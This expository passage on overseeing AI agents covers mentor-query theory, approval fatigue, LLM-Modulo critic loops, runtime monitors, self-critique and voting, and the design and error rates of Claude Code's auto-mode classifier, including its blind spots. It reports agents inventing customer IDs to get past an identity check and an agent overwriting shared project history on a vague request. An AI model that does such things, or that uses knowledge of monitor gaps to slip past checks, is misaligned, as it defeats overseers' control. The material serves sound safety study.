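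The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the mentor's policy and occasionally queries the mentor at random to improve it. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. The random queries keep mistakes rare, and the queries in unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous any one mistake can be.

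In this first model, the agent only had to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to an agent that must also earn rewards, in an environment where some states cannot be reached from others and nobody resets the agent. They illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and an agent that has tried neither can't tell them apart.

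Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who began in the same place, so a choice that leads to Hell counts against the agent on every later step. Some earlier definitions of success would count an agent in Hell as doing well because it makes the best of where it is. Under conditions similar to the earlier ones, Plaut and colleagues prove that the average reward the agent loses per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both shrink to zero.

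The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall extremely slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound over a million steps is 3 percent of steps for $n = 1$, 53 percent for $n = 10$ and 93 percent for $n = 100$. Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions.

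### Mentors who err and agents that do not ask

The guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be careless. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

People may also disagree about what is safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers, each judging the same 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. A model playing three roles is a weak substitute for three people, but colleagues also differ in how much risk they accept.

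The mentor in these theorems decides what to do, whereas a person answering an approval prompt judges what the agent has proposed and can approve it without much thought. The testers who caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands would presumably not have typed the rest themselves. An operator who wants help closer to a mentor's could have the agent ask which folders it may delete before it proposes a command.

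The theorems also assume that the mentor never tires. In Anthropic's study, the testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. Each check may therefore make later ones less effective. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps that each have a 2 percent chance of being harmful and 1,000 that each have a 0.01 percent chance. A person who reviews only the 20 and catches 17 percent of the harmful ones stops 0.068 harmful steps on average. If reviewing all 1,020 lowers the catch rate to 5 percent, the person stops 0.025 on average, despite reviewing 51 times as many steps.

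Turan found the same effect in a simulation. He assumed a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 percent. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it sent 64 percent of actions. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the fatigue he assumed. The figures are also high because he chose hard cases.

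A mentor may be away when the agent needs help. The agent can wait if waiting is safe, but sometimes it isn't. For example, if a server's disk will be full in ten minutes and the server will then stop taking orders, doing nothing also causes a loss. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what the agent may do alone.

The hardest assumption to meet may be that the agent knows when a situation is unfamiliar. The algorithm has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, and Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has built. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would have to place them far apart. Two folders called "backup_old" on different servers can look identical to an agent even if only one has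 a copy elsewhere. If a mentor has allowed the agent to delete the first, it may see no reason to ask about the second.

### When nobody knows the probability of a disaster

All these calculations need values for $p$ and $L$, and nobody has good estimates of them for rare disasters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that testing enough of them would be too expensive for most companies. An operator worried about ruin needs to know about failures far rarer than one in twenty, a rate METR already struggles to measure.

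However, a rough bound on the risk is often enough to decide. For the database worth \$100,000, the 20-second check is worthwhile if more than about 1 step in 24,500 is harmful, so the administrator only has to judge whether the risk could plausibly be above that level.

A clean record is less reassuring than she might expect. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about $3/n$. After a thousand harmless steps, $p$ could still be as high as 0.003. To bring the bound below 1 in 24,500, she would need about 73,500 harmless steps, and more if errors are correlated.

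*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. This works well for common errors, since 300 clean steps lower the upper bound on their rate to 1 percent. But no trial of ordinary length can show that an agent destroys a database less than once in 100,000 steps. The document also recommends matching oversight to each action's risk and reversibility, which an operator can do before the agent has any track record.

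The possible loss is often easier to bound than the probability of harm. If an agent can pay only from an account that holds \$200, its payments can't lose more than about \$200. Even if one payment in a hundred were harmful, the administrator's quick check would cost 56 cents per payment and prevent only about 27 cents of loss.

Where neither bound is reassuring, an operator can forbid a step outright. If the agent's work on the step is worth $B$, and false alarms cost nothing, this is better than running the step with a check when

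$$p(1-d)L > B - c.$$

If a step has a one in a thousand chance of causing a \$1 million loss, and a checker catches 83 percent of harmful steps, the remaining expected loss is \$170. If the agent would only save someone ten minutes, that person should do the step by hand, unless they are even more likely to get it wrong. Anthropic's checker should never approve certain steps, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. Users who want to take such a step have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, and organisations can add their own prohibitions.

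Banning steps outright works only for a limited list of them. If the operator treated a disaster as infinitely bad, any chance of one would rule out a step, and the agent could not even compress a log file. The administrator might forbid the agent to delete any folder with "backup" in its name. She would not need to estimate any probabilities, and she could delete an unneeded backup herself in a minute. But the rule would not protect last year's accounts if someone had saved them in a folder called "misc".

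## Checking with a program

A rule that protects every folder with "backup" in its name is a small checking program. It runs in a fraction of a second and applies the same test to every command. Larger programs can test a whole plan before it starts or monitor a run step by step.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that language models could plan by themselves, but they did propose a use for them in planning. In their LLM-Modulo framework, a language model suggests plans and a set of critics tests them:

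1. The model receives the task and writes a plan.
2. A translator, which may be another language model, rewrites the plan in the form that each critic can read.
3. Every critic tests the plan.
4. If all the critics that test correctness accept it, the loop ends and the plan goes to the user or to the software that will carry it out.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into one message, and the model writes a new plan.
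6. If no plan has passed after a set number of rounds, the loop ends without one.

A hard critic tests correctness, for example whether each step can run when its turn comes, whether the times fit together, or whether there is enough money or disk space. The validator VAL, a simulator or a set of software tests can serve as a hard critic. A soft critic judges qualities that are hard to define exactly, such as style or fit with the user's preferences, and may itself be a language model. Its objections also go back to the planning model, but a plan can pass without resolving them.

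People have two jobs in this design. An expert supplies the description that the critics work from, once for each kind of task, and can do so by correcting a language model's first draft. The user then fills in whatever is missing from each request. Nobody approves individual plans. Doing so would take time, and Kambhampati and colleagues also worried that someone who keeps prompting a model until its plan looks right may be supplying the solution without noticing.

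If someone has written a complete formal description, a classical planner can often find a plan too, with much less computation. Valmeekam and colleagues ran the classical planner Fast Downward on 600 Blocksworld tasks. It solved all of them, averaging 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds per task and failed some. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this but reply that critics are easier to combine than planners. One critic can add up prices while another runs a simulation, and nobody has to express both in a single language that a planner can search.

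### One itinerary in three rounds

In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on TravelPlanner, a standard set of travel requests. One request is for a one-person trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach from 13 to 15 March 2022, on a budget of \$1,400.

Here is how the loop might handle it, with invented prices. Flights and meals cost \$780 in every plan, and only the hotel changes.

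| Round | Hotel, two nights | Shortest stay accepted | Total cost | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$660 | Three nights | \$1,440 | Over budget by \$40; stay too short |
| 2 | \$700 | Two nights | \$1,480 | Over budget by \$80 |
| 3 | \$480 | One night | \$1,260 | None |

In the first round, one critic adds up the prices and another looks up the hotel's booking rules. Each finds a violation, and the controller sends both to the model along with the original request. The model then picks a hotel that accepts two nights but costs more, so the second plan breaks only one rule, but by a wider margin. The third plan passes. A soft critic might still flag that the flight home leaves at six in the morning, but the plan is already valid.

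Gundawar and colleagues found that the critics for cost and accommodation were among those that flagged problems most often. They also noted that fixing one violation can cause another, since changing the hotel can affect both transport and budget.

### Tests of the loop in 2024

Arizona State University researchers ran the same 180 TravelPlanner requests with several models. The results for the two 2023 models in the table below come from the first experiment. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) added GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Valmeekam and colleagues added o1-preview.

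| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Correct with critics, up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 65% |

These models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a 2026 model would succeed. The more lasting result is that the critics make it possible to tell which requests were solved. On a single attempt, o1-preview produced 18 correct itineraries among 180 answers, and the user had to find them. With the critics, it produced 117 itineraries that had passed every test, and the software could mark the other 63 requests as unsolved.

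Compared with single attempts, the extra rounds raised the total cost of the itineraries from \$68 to \$432, but the cost per correct itinerary fell slightly, from \$3.79 to \$3.69. On Sokoban, the loop raised o1-preview's success rate from 13 to 44 percent, but it also raised the cost per solved puzzle from \$6 to about \$8.50. A small model in a loop can also be cheaper than a stronger model without one. For scheduling meetings, GPT-4o-mini with up to 50 rounds reached 97 percent for \$2.48, while o1-mini alone reached 94 percent for \$2.70.

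It is less clear how much the critics' feedback helped, because Valmeekam and colleagues compared the loop only with a single attempt. If o1-preview had a 10 percent chance on every travel request each time it tried, ten attempts without any feedback would solve

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65 \text{ percent}$$

of them, the same share as the loop. But some requests are surely harder than others, and blind retries would then solve fewer than this.

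Feedback from the checking program probably helped o1-preview on 110 hard Blocksworld tasks. The model solved 24 percent of them on a single attempt and 98 percent within seven rounds, whereas seven attempts without feedback would have solved at most about 85 percent. Valmeekam and colleagues could not see how o1-preview used the feedback, because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning.

The critics in the TravelPlanner experiments applied the benchmark's own scoring rules, so an accepted itinerary could not be marked wrong. The experiments therefore measured how often the models could satisfy those rules, not whether the rules covered everything a traveller cares about.

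In the first experiment, the results list a delivered plan for all 180 requests given to GPT-4-Turbo, although only about 37 plans were correct. The researchers apparently scored the last rejected plan when the rounds ran out. That is harmless in a test, but an operator who connects such a loop to a booking service has to make sure the software discards that plan.

### What acceptance guarantees

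If every hard critic is sound, any plan that the loop accepts satisfies the formal description, however poor the language model is. When Kambhampati and colleagues disguised the names in Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved only about 10 percent of the tasks even with VAL's feedback, but every plan that passed was valid for the description.

The loop is not guaranteed to find a plan. The critics can only check the plans the model generates, so more rounds will not help if the model never generates a valid one. Planning researchers call a system complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and the loop is complete only if the model eventually generates a valid plan for every problem that has one.

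Acceptance also doesn't show that the description matches the world. The Myrtle Beach hotel may have raised its prices since someone last updated the list. Acceptance doesn't show that the user stated the goal correctly either. If the traveller is going to a wedding on the evening of the 15th and forgot to say so, a plan that flies them home that afternoon passes every test.

Gaps in the description matter more on hard tasks. Suppose 5 in 100 of a model's plans are wrong in a way the critics can't detect. If 45 in 100 are right and the critics reject the other 50, one in ten accepted plans is wrong. On a harder task where only 5 in 100 are right, half the accepted plans are wrong. More rounds produce more accepted plans, but they don't reduce the share that are wrong unless the feedback improves the model's plans.

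Language models can help write the description, but the evidence on how well is mixed. In the first TravelPlanner experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics for budgets, room types and other constraints that needed only small corrections, mostly to how they called other functions. But the researchers already had working critics to compare the new ones with, and adding up a budget is easy to program.

Dantas and colleagues cite a harder test, in which GPT-4o turned ordinary English into PDDL problem files. Of these files, 96.1 percent followed PDDL's rules, but only 24.8 percent described the intended problem. A model trained for the task reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. Errors of this kind are dangerous because a verifier will check a plan against the wrong problem without detecting the mistake.

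In another study in the survey, a program translated English requirements into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Its translations were correct 44 percent of the time without help and 86 percent of the time when a person could clear up ambiguities. This result supports the once-per-problem role that Kambhampati and colleagues gave users.

### Rules that apply during a run

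A program called a monitor can test each tool call just before the harness runs it. This works for agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last, for which a loop that checks complete plans is no use. The simplest rules each apply to a single call, such as a rule that blocks any payment above \$200. A monitor called AgentSpec lets the operator choose whether breaking a rule blocks the action, redirects it or only records it. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe executions by coding agents and took milliseconds per rule.

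Other rules depend on what has happened earlier. Temporal logic can express these with a few extra symbols, such as $\mathbf{G}$ for "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "at some later moment". Let $d_x$ mean that the agent deletes folder $x$, and $b_x$ that a backup of $x$ exists. The rule "never delete before a backup exists" is then

$$\mathbf{G}(\neg b_x \Rightarrow \neg d_x),$$

or, in words, whenever folder $x$ has no backup, the agent does not delete it.

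On the full server, a monitor with this rule blocks line 3 of the plan, which deletes "backup_old". If the agent then copies the folder to another machine, the monitor can compare the copy with the original and allow the deletion. The rule applies to every folder, so it also protects the accounts in "misc".

The rule would be much weaker if the monitor only required the agent to have copied the folder at some earlier point. The agent could copy the folder, delete the copy because the other machine was also full, and then delete the original. Both deletions would obey the weaker rule if the monitor didn't require a backup of the copy itself. To enforce the stronger rule, the monitor has to check whether a backup exists at the moment of deletion, and it can't rely on the agent's statement that it made one.

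A monitor has more trouble with rules about what must happen later. Suppose the agent has to stop the company's order service while it compresses the logs. The rule that it must restart the service afterwards is

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{stop} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{start}).$$

No single step breaks this rule, because the agent could always restart the service later. The monitor can stop the agent from finishing while the service is down, but if the agent crashes, the service stays down unless another program restarts it.

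Operators can also build rules into the tools. If an agent can run any command, the monitor has to predict what each one will do from its text. On the full server, the operator could instead provide one tool that compresses log files and another that removes unused container images. Each would have a typed permission, which allows one kind of operation on one kind of object. Before compressing a file, the first tool would follow any links to find the file's real location and check that it was a log. The agent would then have no tool for deleting "backup_old", however it worded the request. But someone has to build a tool for every legitimate job, and the agent can't improvise when an unexpected job comes up.

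When developers fix an agent's possible steps in advance, a program can check all the paths through them before the agent runs. Dantas and colleagues describe one such program, AgentProof, which found structural defects in 27 percent of 18 workflows and violations of a rule requiring human approval in 55 percent. It took less than a second to check workflows with up to 5,000 points. It can't check steps that an agent invents while running.

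### What the agent does after a block

Blocking a harmful step doesn't complete the user's task, and the agent may try to get around the block. One study in the survey tested two fairly small models as customer-service agents in a simulation. The monitor stopped up to 94 percent of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and within the rules. When a monitor blocked the normal route, agents often made up customer identification numbers to get past the identity check. Dantas and colleagues use the study's term for this loss of useful work, the "verifier tax".

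The survey gives this finding its lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study in one narrow setting. Someone who worries mainly about permanent loss may also accept a low completion rate. If the agent on the full server frees no space but leaves the accounts alone, the administrator has lost only an afternoon. The invented identification numbers are more worrying, because a monitor without a list of real customers might accept them.

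A monitor can do better if it helps the agent find a permitted step. Another system in the survey, Agent-C, checks rules while the model is still writing a tool call and steers it towards one that complies. In simulated shop and airline tasks, GPT-5 obeyed the rules in 83.7 percent of cases without Agent-C and in all cases with it. Its task score also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Full compliance is expected from a program that rules out every other call, so the higher task score is more informative. It suggests that how much enforcement reduces task success depends partly on whether the agent gets a refusal or a usable alternative.

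### Plans that are too long to verify

According to Dantas and colleagues, current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded settings such as household robotics or customer service. They consider plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open settings, such as software engineering or web browsing, beyond existing approaches.

VAL could check the plans with hundreds of steps mentioned earlier because it had a complete description in which every action had one known outcome. It only had to follow a single sequence. A verifier for an open setting also has to cover what happens if a command fails, a web page changes or the agent chooses differently. If each step can turn out in only two ways, a 30-step plan has about a billion possible histories and a 50-step plan about a quadrillion. Verifiers save work by merging histories that lead to the same state, but the number of states can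 also grow exponentially.

A monitor that tests one step at a time does not have this problem, because its work on each step needn't grow with the length of the run. But it can't predict whether a permitted step will lead to trouble twenty steps later. ProbGuard, also in the survey, is designed to predict such trouble from records of earlier runs. It estimates how likely the agent is to reach a forbidden state and warns when the probability gets too high. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agents still completed 80 percent of their tasks. Its estimates may be poor for an agent in a new setting, where there are no earlier runs to learn from.

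### Tasks without a formal description

The main objection to relying on programs as checkers is that most office and web tasks have no formal description. No simple set of rules can determine whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful, or whether a summary leaves out the main point of a report. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly see little possibility of a verifier for essays.

An operator can forbid the agent to attach anything from the payroll folder, or hold back refunds above \$200, without defining what makes a good email or good customer service. Dantas and colleagues suggest verifying only the dangerous parts of a long plan, such as logins, deletions and payments, because most of the steps around them are harmless. They add that nobody has yet studied how well software can pick out those parts.

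*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) tested a partial description on robots. An engineer wrote down what each of the robot's actions requires and changes, without describing everything that might happen in a home. The language model proposed actions, and the program blocked any whose requirements were not met. A classical planner took over the parts of a task that the description covered. In AlfWorld, the system succeeded on 99 percent of the household tasks. With a real four-legged robot, it completed all ten tasks, compared with five for the language model alone and three for the classical planner alone.

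Ten tasks is a very small sample, and agents can recover from most mistakes in AlfWorld. The classical planner also contributed to the improvement, along with the checking. Still, the results show that a description can be useful even when it is far from complete.

Partial rules protect only against dangers that someone has thought of. Before the accident at PocketOS, an operator listing the risks of a routine task in the test environment might well have left out the deletion of a storage volume at the hosting company. A list of permitted actions is safer in this respect, because the monitor stops everything that isn't on it. With such a list, the agent on the full server could look at folders and compress old logs without asking. The monitor would stop it from deleting "backup_old", but also from running many harmless commands that nobody had thought to include.

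## Checking with another model

A language model can judge a command that no rule mentions. On the full server, it could allow harmless commands that are missing from the list of permitted actions. It could also reject a command to delete the folder "misc" if it had information that the folder held last year's accounts. But it can also allow harmful commands and block harmless ones, and how often it does either varies greatly with what it has to judge and what its prompt contains.

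### A model judging its own plans

The simplest check is to ask the model that wrote a plan whether the plan is right, and to have it try again if the answer is no. Many researchers expected this to work because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested the idea on GPT-4 with 100 problems of each of four kinds. The first two kinds were Blocksworld and its disguised version. The third was the Game of 24, in which the model had to combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The fourth was graph colouring, in which it had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour.

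GPT-4 wrote an answer and then judged it in reply to a separate prompt. If it found a fault, it received its own criticism and all its earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a sound verifier judged the answers and gave the model feedback on what was wrong. In a third, the model got no feedback and received only the original question again until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

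| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Verifier with feedback (best version) | Verifier without feedback, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-critique made the results worse on three of the four tasks, mostly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and in its criticisms it often cited links that were not in the network. Overall it judged 72 percent of 500 colourings correctly, less than the 76 percent it would have scored by rejecting every one.

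After rejecting a correct answer, the model wrote worse ones, and the researchers scored the last one. An operator who discards rejected plans would avoid that problem, but the agent would rarely act. The errors in Blocksworld are more worrying for an operator who wants to run accepted plans directly, because GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 wrong plans there, or 19 percent.

Asking the same question repeatedly without feedback kept most of the verifier's benefit. With 25 attempts, it beat every version with feedback on three of the tasks. The exception was Blocksworld, where pointing out the first mistake in each plan raised the score to 87 percent, compared with 72 percent for 25 attempts. Most of the improvement therefore came from reliably recognising correct answers, which self-critique did not do.

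*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The prompt told the model to check each action's preconditions and write down the new state, as VAL does in code. On Blocksworld tasks with up to five blocks, the share of correct plans rose from 49.8 to 89.3 percent when each plan was judged by a vote among five separate critiques. With VAL as the judge, the share was 91.5 percent.

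Most of the improvement came from the instructions. On tasks with up to seven blocks, self-critique with the full instructions raised the score from 55.7 to 79.5 percent. The researchers then removed the rules of the domain from the prompt, then the step-by-step procedure, and finally the instruction to verify each action. With all three gone, self-critique raised the score only from 56.1 to 57.5 percent. A request to "check your plan carefully" therefore probably helps little by itself.

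Even with good instructions, the model's most common error was accepting a wrong plan. The model had a complete formal description of each task, and an operator with that description could run VAL instead. The administrator has no such description of her server, so the experiment gives little idea of how well self-critique would work there.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Stechly and colleagues with the reasoning models released since. Corrêa and colleagues tested whether newer models could write valid plans, not whether they could judge their own. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), the models only translated each plan into a formal description, which a program then checked. This method was about 96 percent accurate with GPT-5 and about 52 percent with GPT-4o. Some of GPT-5's translations passed even though they did not fully match the original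 plan.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared many pairings of models on a range of tasks and found that models gained little from checking their own answers. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and there is some evidence that training them to reason at length may strengthen this bias.

### A separate judge

A separate model at least begins its check without having written the plan. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), models judged 100 sequences of household-robot actions, covering 15 kinds of task. The judge read the goal and the sequence and marked unnecessary, contradictory or missing steps. A second model then revised the sequence and the judge checked it again, for up to five rounds.

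The researchers measured recall, the share of faulty steps that the judge flagged, and precision, the share of flagged steps that were faulty. In a single round, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest recall, at 80 percent, with a precision of 93 percent. DeepSeek-R1 flagged only 68 percent of the faulty steps, but every step it flagged was faulty. A simple rule-based program flagged 22 percent of the faulty steps.

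Further rounds helped some judges more than others. Gemini 2.5's recall rose from 74 percent to between 84 and 89 percent, depending on which model made the revisions, while DeepSeek-R1 did not improve. Of all sequences, 62 percent were settled after one round and 96.5 percent after three. But a sequence counted as settled when the judge had no more objections, so it could still contain faults the judge had missed.

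High precision in a test like this can also be misleading, because precision depends on how common faults are. Suppose 10 of every 100 steps are faulty. A judge with 80 percent recall and 93 percent precision then wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred harmless steps. If only one step in a thousand is faulty, and the judge's recall and rate of wrong flags stay the same, about 11 percent of its objections are right. That is about eight mistaken objections for every correct one, and the person reviewing them may start to ignore them all.

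These results may also apply only partly to plans by AI agents, because the sequences were recordings of people operating a robot. Most of the faults were wasted actions, such as picking up a remote control while cooking or switching off a microwave that was never on. A model may notice a person's mistakes more easily than ones it would have made itself. The judges also had trouble with steps that made sense only within a longer sequence. They missed cases where the person picked up an object far too early, and objected to some preparations that the task needed.

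### Voting on each step

Several copies of one model can also check each other by voting. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves.

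The model was gpt-4.1-mini, which is fairly small and does not reason at length. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position. The software repeated each prompt until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then put the new position in the prompt for the next move.

If each answer is right with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), an answer that needs a lead of $k$ votes is right with probability

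$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

A model that makes one error in a thousand answers and always takes its first answer has practically no chance of getting through a million moves without an error. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. In the actual run, the model made over a million moves without an error.

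Voting worked partly because the prompt included a strategy. Every position had a single right move, and the model only had to apply known rules to find it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It gave models an explicit method for a version of the same puzzle and found that their failures were consistent with a build-up of small random errors, which voting can remove.

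The errors also had to be nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sample positions, it never got the same position wrong both times. A few positions were still harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers found that very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of confusion, so the software threw them away instead of trying to repair them. This reduced the number of positions where the first two votes were both wrong.

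If a model is wrong more often than right, and its wrong answers agree, voting makes matters worse. At $p = 0.4$, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right answer to 23 percent. Stechly and colleagues also tried voting, by taking the most common of 15 complete answers. This scored 42 percent on Blocksworld, against 40 percent for a single attempt, and did no better on the other tasks. A complete plan can be wrong in many more ways than a single move, and when several plans are right, they split the vote.

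On the full server, voting could catch a mistyped path, since several copies of the model are unlikely to make the same typo. It would help much less with the decision to delete "backup_old". Every copy would have the same folder name and no information about whether a backup existed elsewhere, so they could easily all give the same wrong answer.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented case of a model replacing the person who answers approval prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from release 2.1.283. Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

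1. Tools that can only read or search run without a check, as do actions that the user has allowed in advance with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow the action. This tier includes typed commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Some users have rules that allow very broad actions, such as running any Python program. Auto mode suspends these rules because the riskiest commands would otherwise never reach the classifier. The agent on the full server works entirely through typed commands, so nearly all its steps would fall into the third tier.

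When Anthropic published the design in March 2026, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or interfering with other people's work, and a short list of exceptions. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the user is working on, but an organisation can add its own servers and services. The prompt also instructs the classifier to judge an action by what it would do, however the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider what the script contains.

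The classifier first outputs a single word, yes or no, and is prompted to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this point. If the output is to block the action, the classifier runs again on the same material, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The second run is slower, but the software can reuse most of the work from the first because only the last instruction differs.

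The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. An agent about to delete a folder might wrongly write that the user had approved the deletion, and a classifier that read this might accept the claim. The classifier also doesn't see the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file could contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and warns it about anything suspicious.

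Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different inputs. Including the explanations and results made it do worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped. When given only the commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier doesn't receive what the agent has learned. If the agent lists the contents of "backup_old" and finds the only copy of the accounts, the classifier gets the request for disk space and the command to delete the folder, but not the list. Anthropic has since partly fixed this by having the software look up some facts itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the classifier now receives the project's current state, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

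Agents that hand part of a job to another agent need an extra check. The second agent gets its instructions from the first, so everything it does can look as if the user had asked for it. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts, when it can still compare them with what the user wrote. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and adds a warning if something looks wrong.

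### What the published error rates show

In Anthropic's March figures, the two looks together raised false alarms on 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of overstepping. The second look clears some actions that the first would have blocked, including about 810 of every 10,000 harmless actions but also about 10 of every 100 harmful ones.

If one action in a thousand is harmful, the second look prevents about 780 false alarms for each additional harmful action it lets through. Without it, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of twenty refusals after about 235 actions instead of 5,000. Most people writing ordinary software would find so many false refusals intolerable, but someone protecting a production database might accept them.

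The false-alarm rate is fairly precise, since chance alone would be unlikely to shift it by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The miss rate is much less so, because 17 percent of 52 is only about 9 cases. A rough 95 percent interval is

$$0.17 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{52}} \approx 0.17 \pm 0.10,$$

or 7 to 27 percent. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 9 to 30 percent. The classifier might miss one harmful action in eleven or nearly one in three.

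Even this interval accounts only for chance. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to adjust the first look and to compare versions of the classifier's input, and a checker usually does somewhat better on cases used to design it than on new ones. The full process missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders, but these attempts were probably easier to recognise than the actions of an agent that goes too far while trying to help.

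In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. The request was related to the action but did not mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as permission for similar ones.

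The classifier could misread the administrator's request in the same way. She asked for disk space, and deleting "backup_old" would provide it. If she had let the agent delete a folder called "temp_old" an hour earlier, the classifier might treat that as permission to delete "backup_old" too. Anthropic tried to solve the problem by changing the prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good. A stricter classifier would presumably block many actions that users had meant to allow.

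### Shared blind spots and the developer's interest

Like the classifier, the agent that tried to overwrite the shared history mistook a vague instruction for permission. This may be a coincidence, because vague instructions are hard for any reader. But both models came from Anthropic, and models with similar training may tend to misread the same instructions.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that a checker was less useful the more its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. A checker from a different family of models often helped more than one from the same family. As models became stronger, they got worse at checking themselves and better at checking models from other families. The paper tested problems with known answers, and judging whether an agent's action is permitted may be different. Still, the results give an operator some reason to choose a checker from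 another developer, although that means sending the agent's commands to a second company.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one source of shared error, because those explanations can no longer lead the classifier to a bad decision. It does not remove errors that come from habits both models acquired in training. The 17 percent miss rate already includes any such errors that the classifier shared with the agents that produced the 52 cases. But a newer agent may make different mistakes, and the classifier may miss a different share of them.

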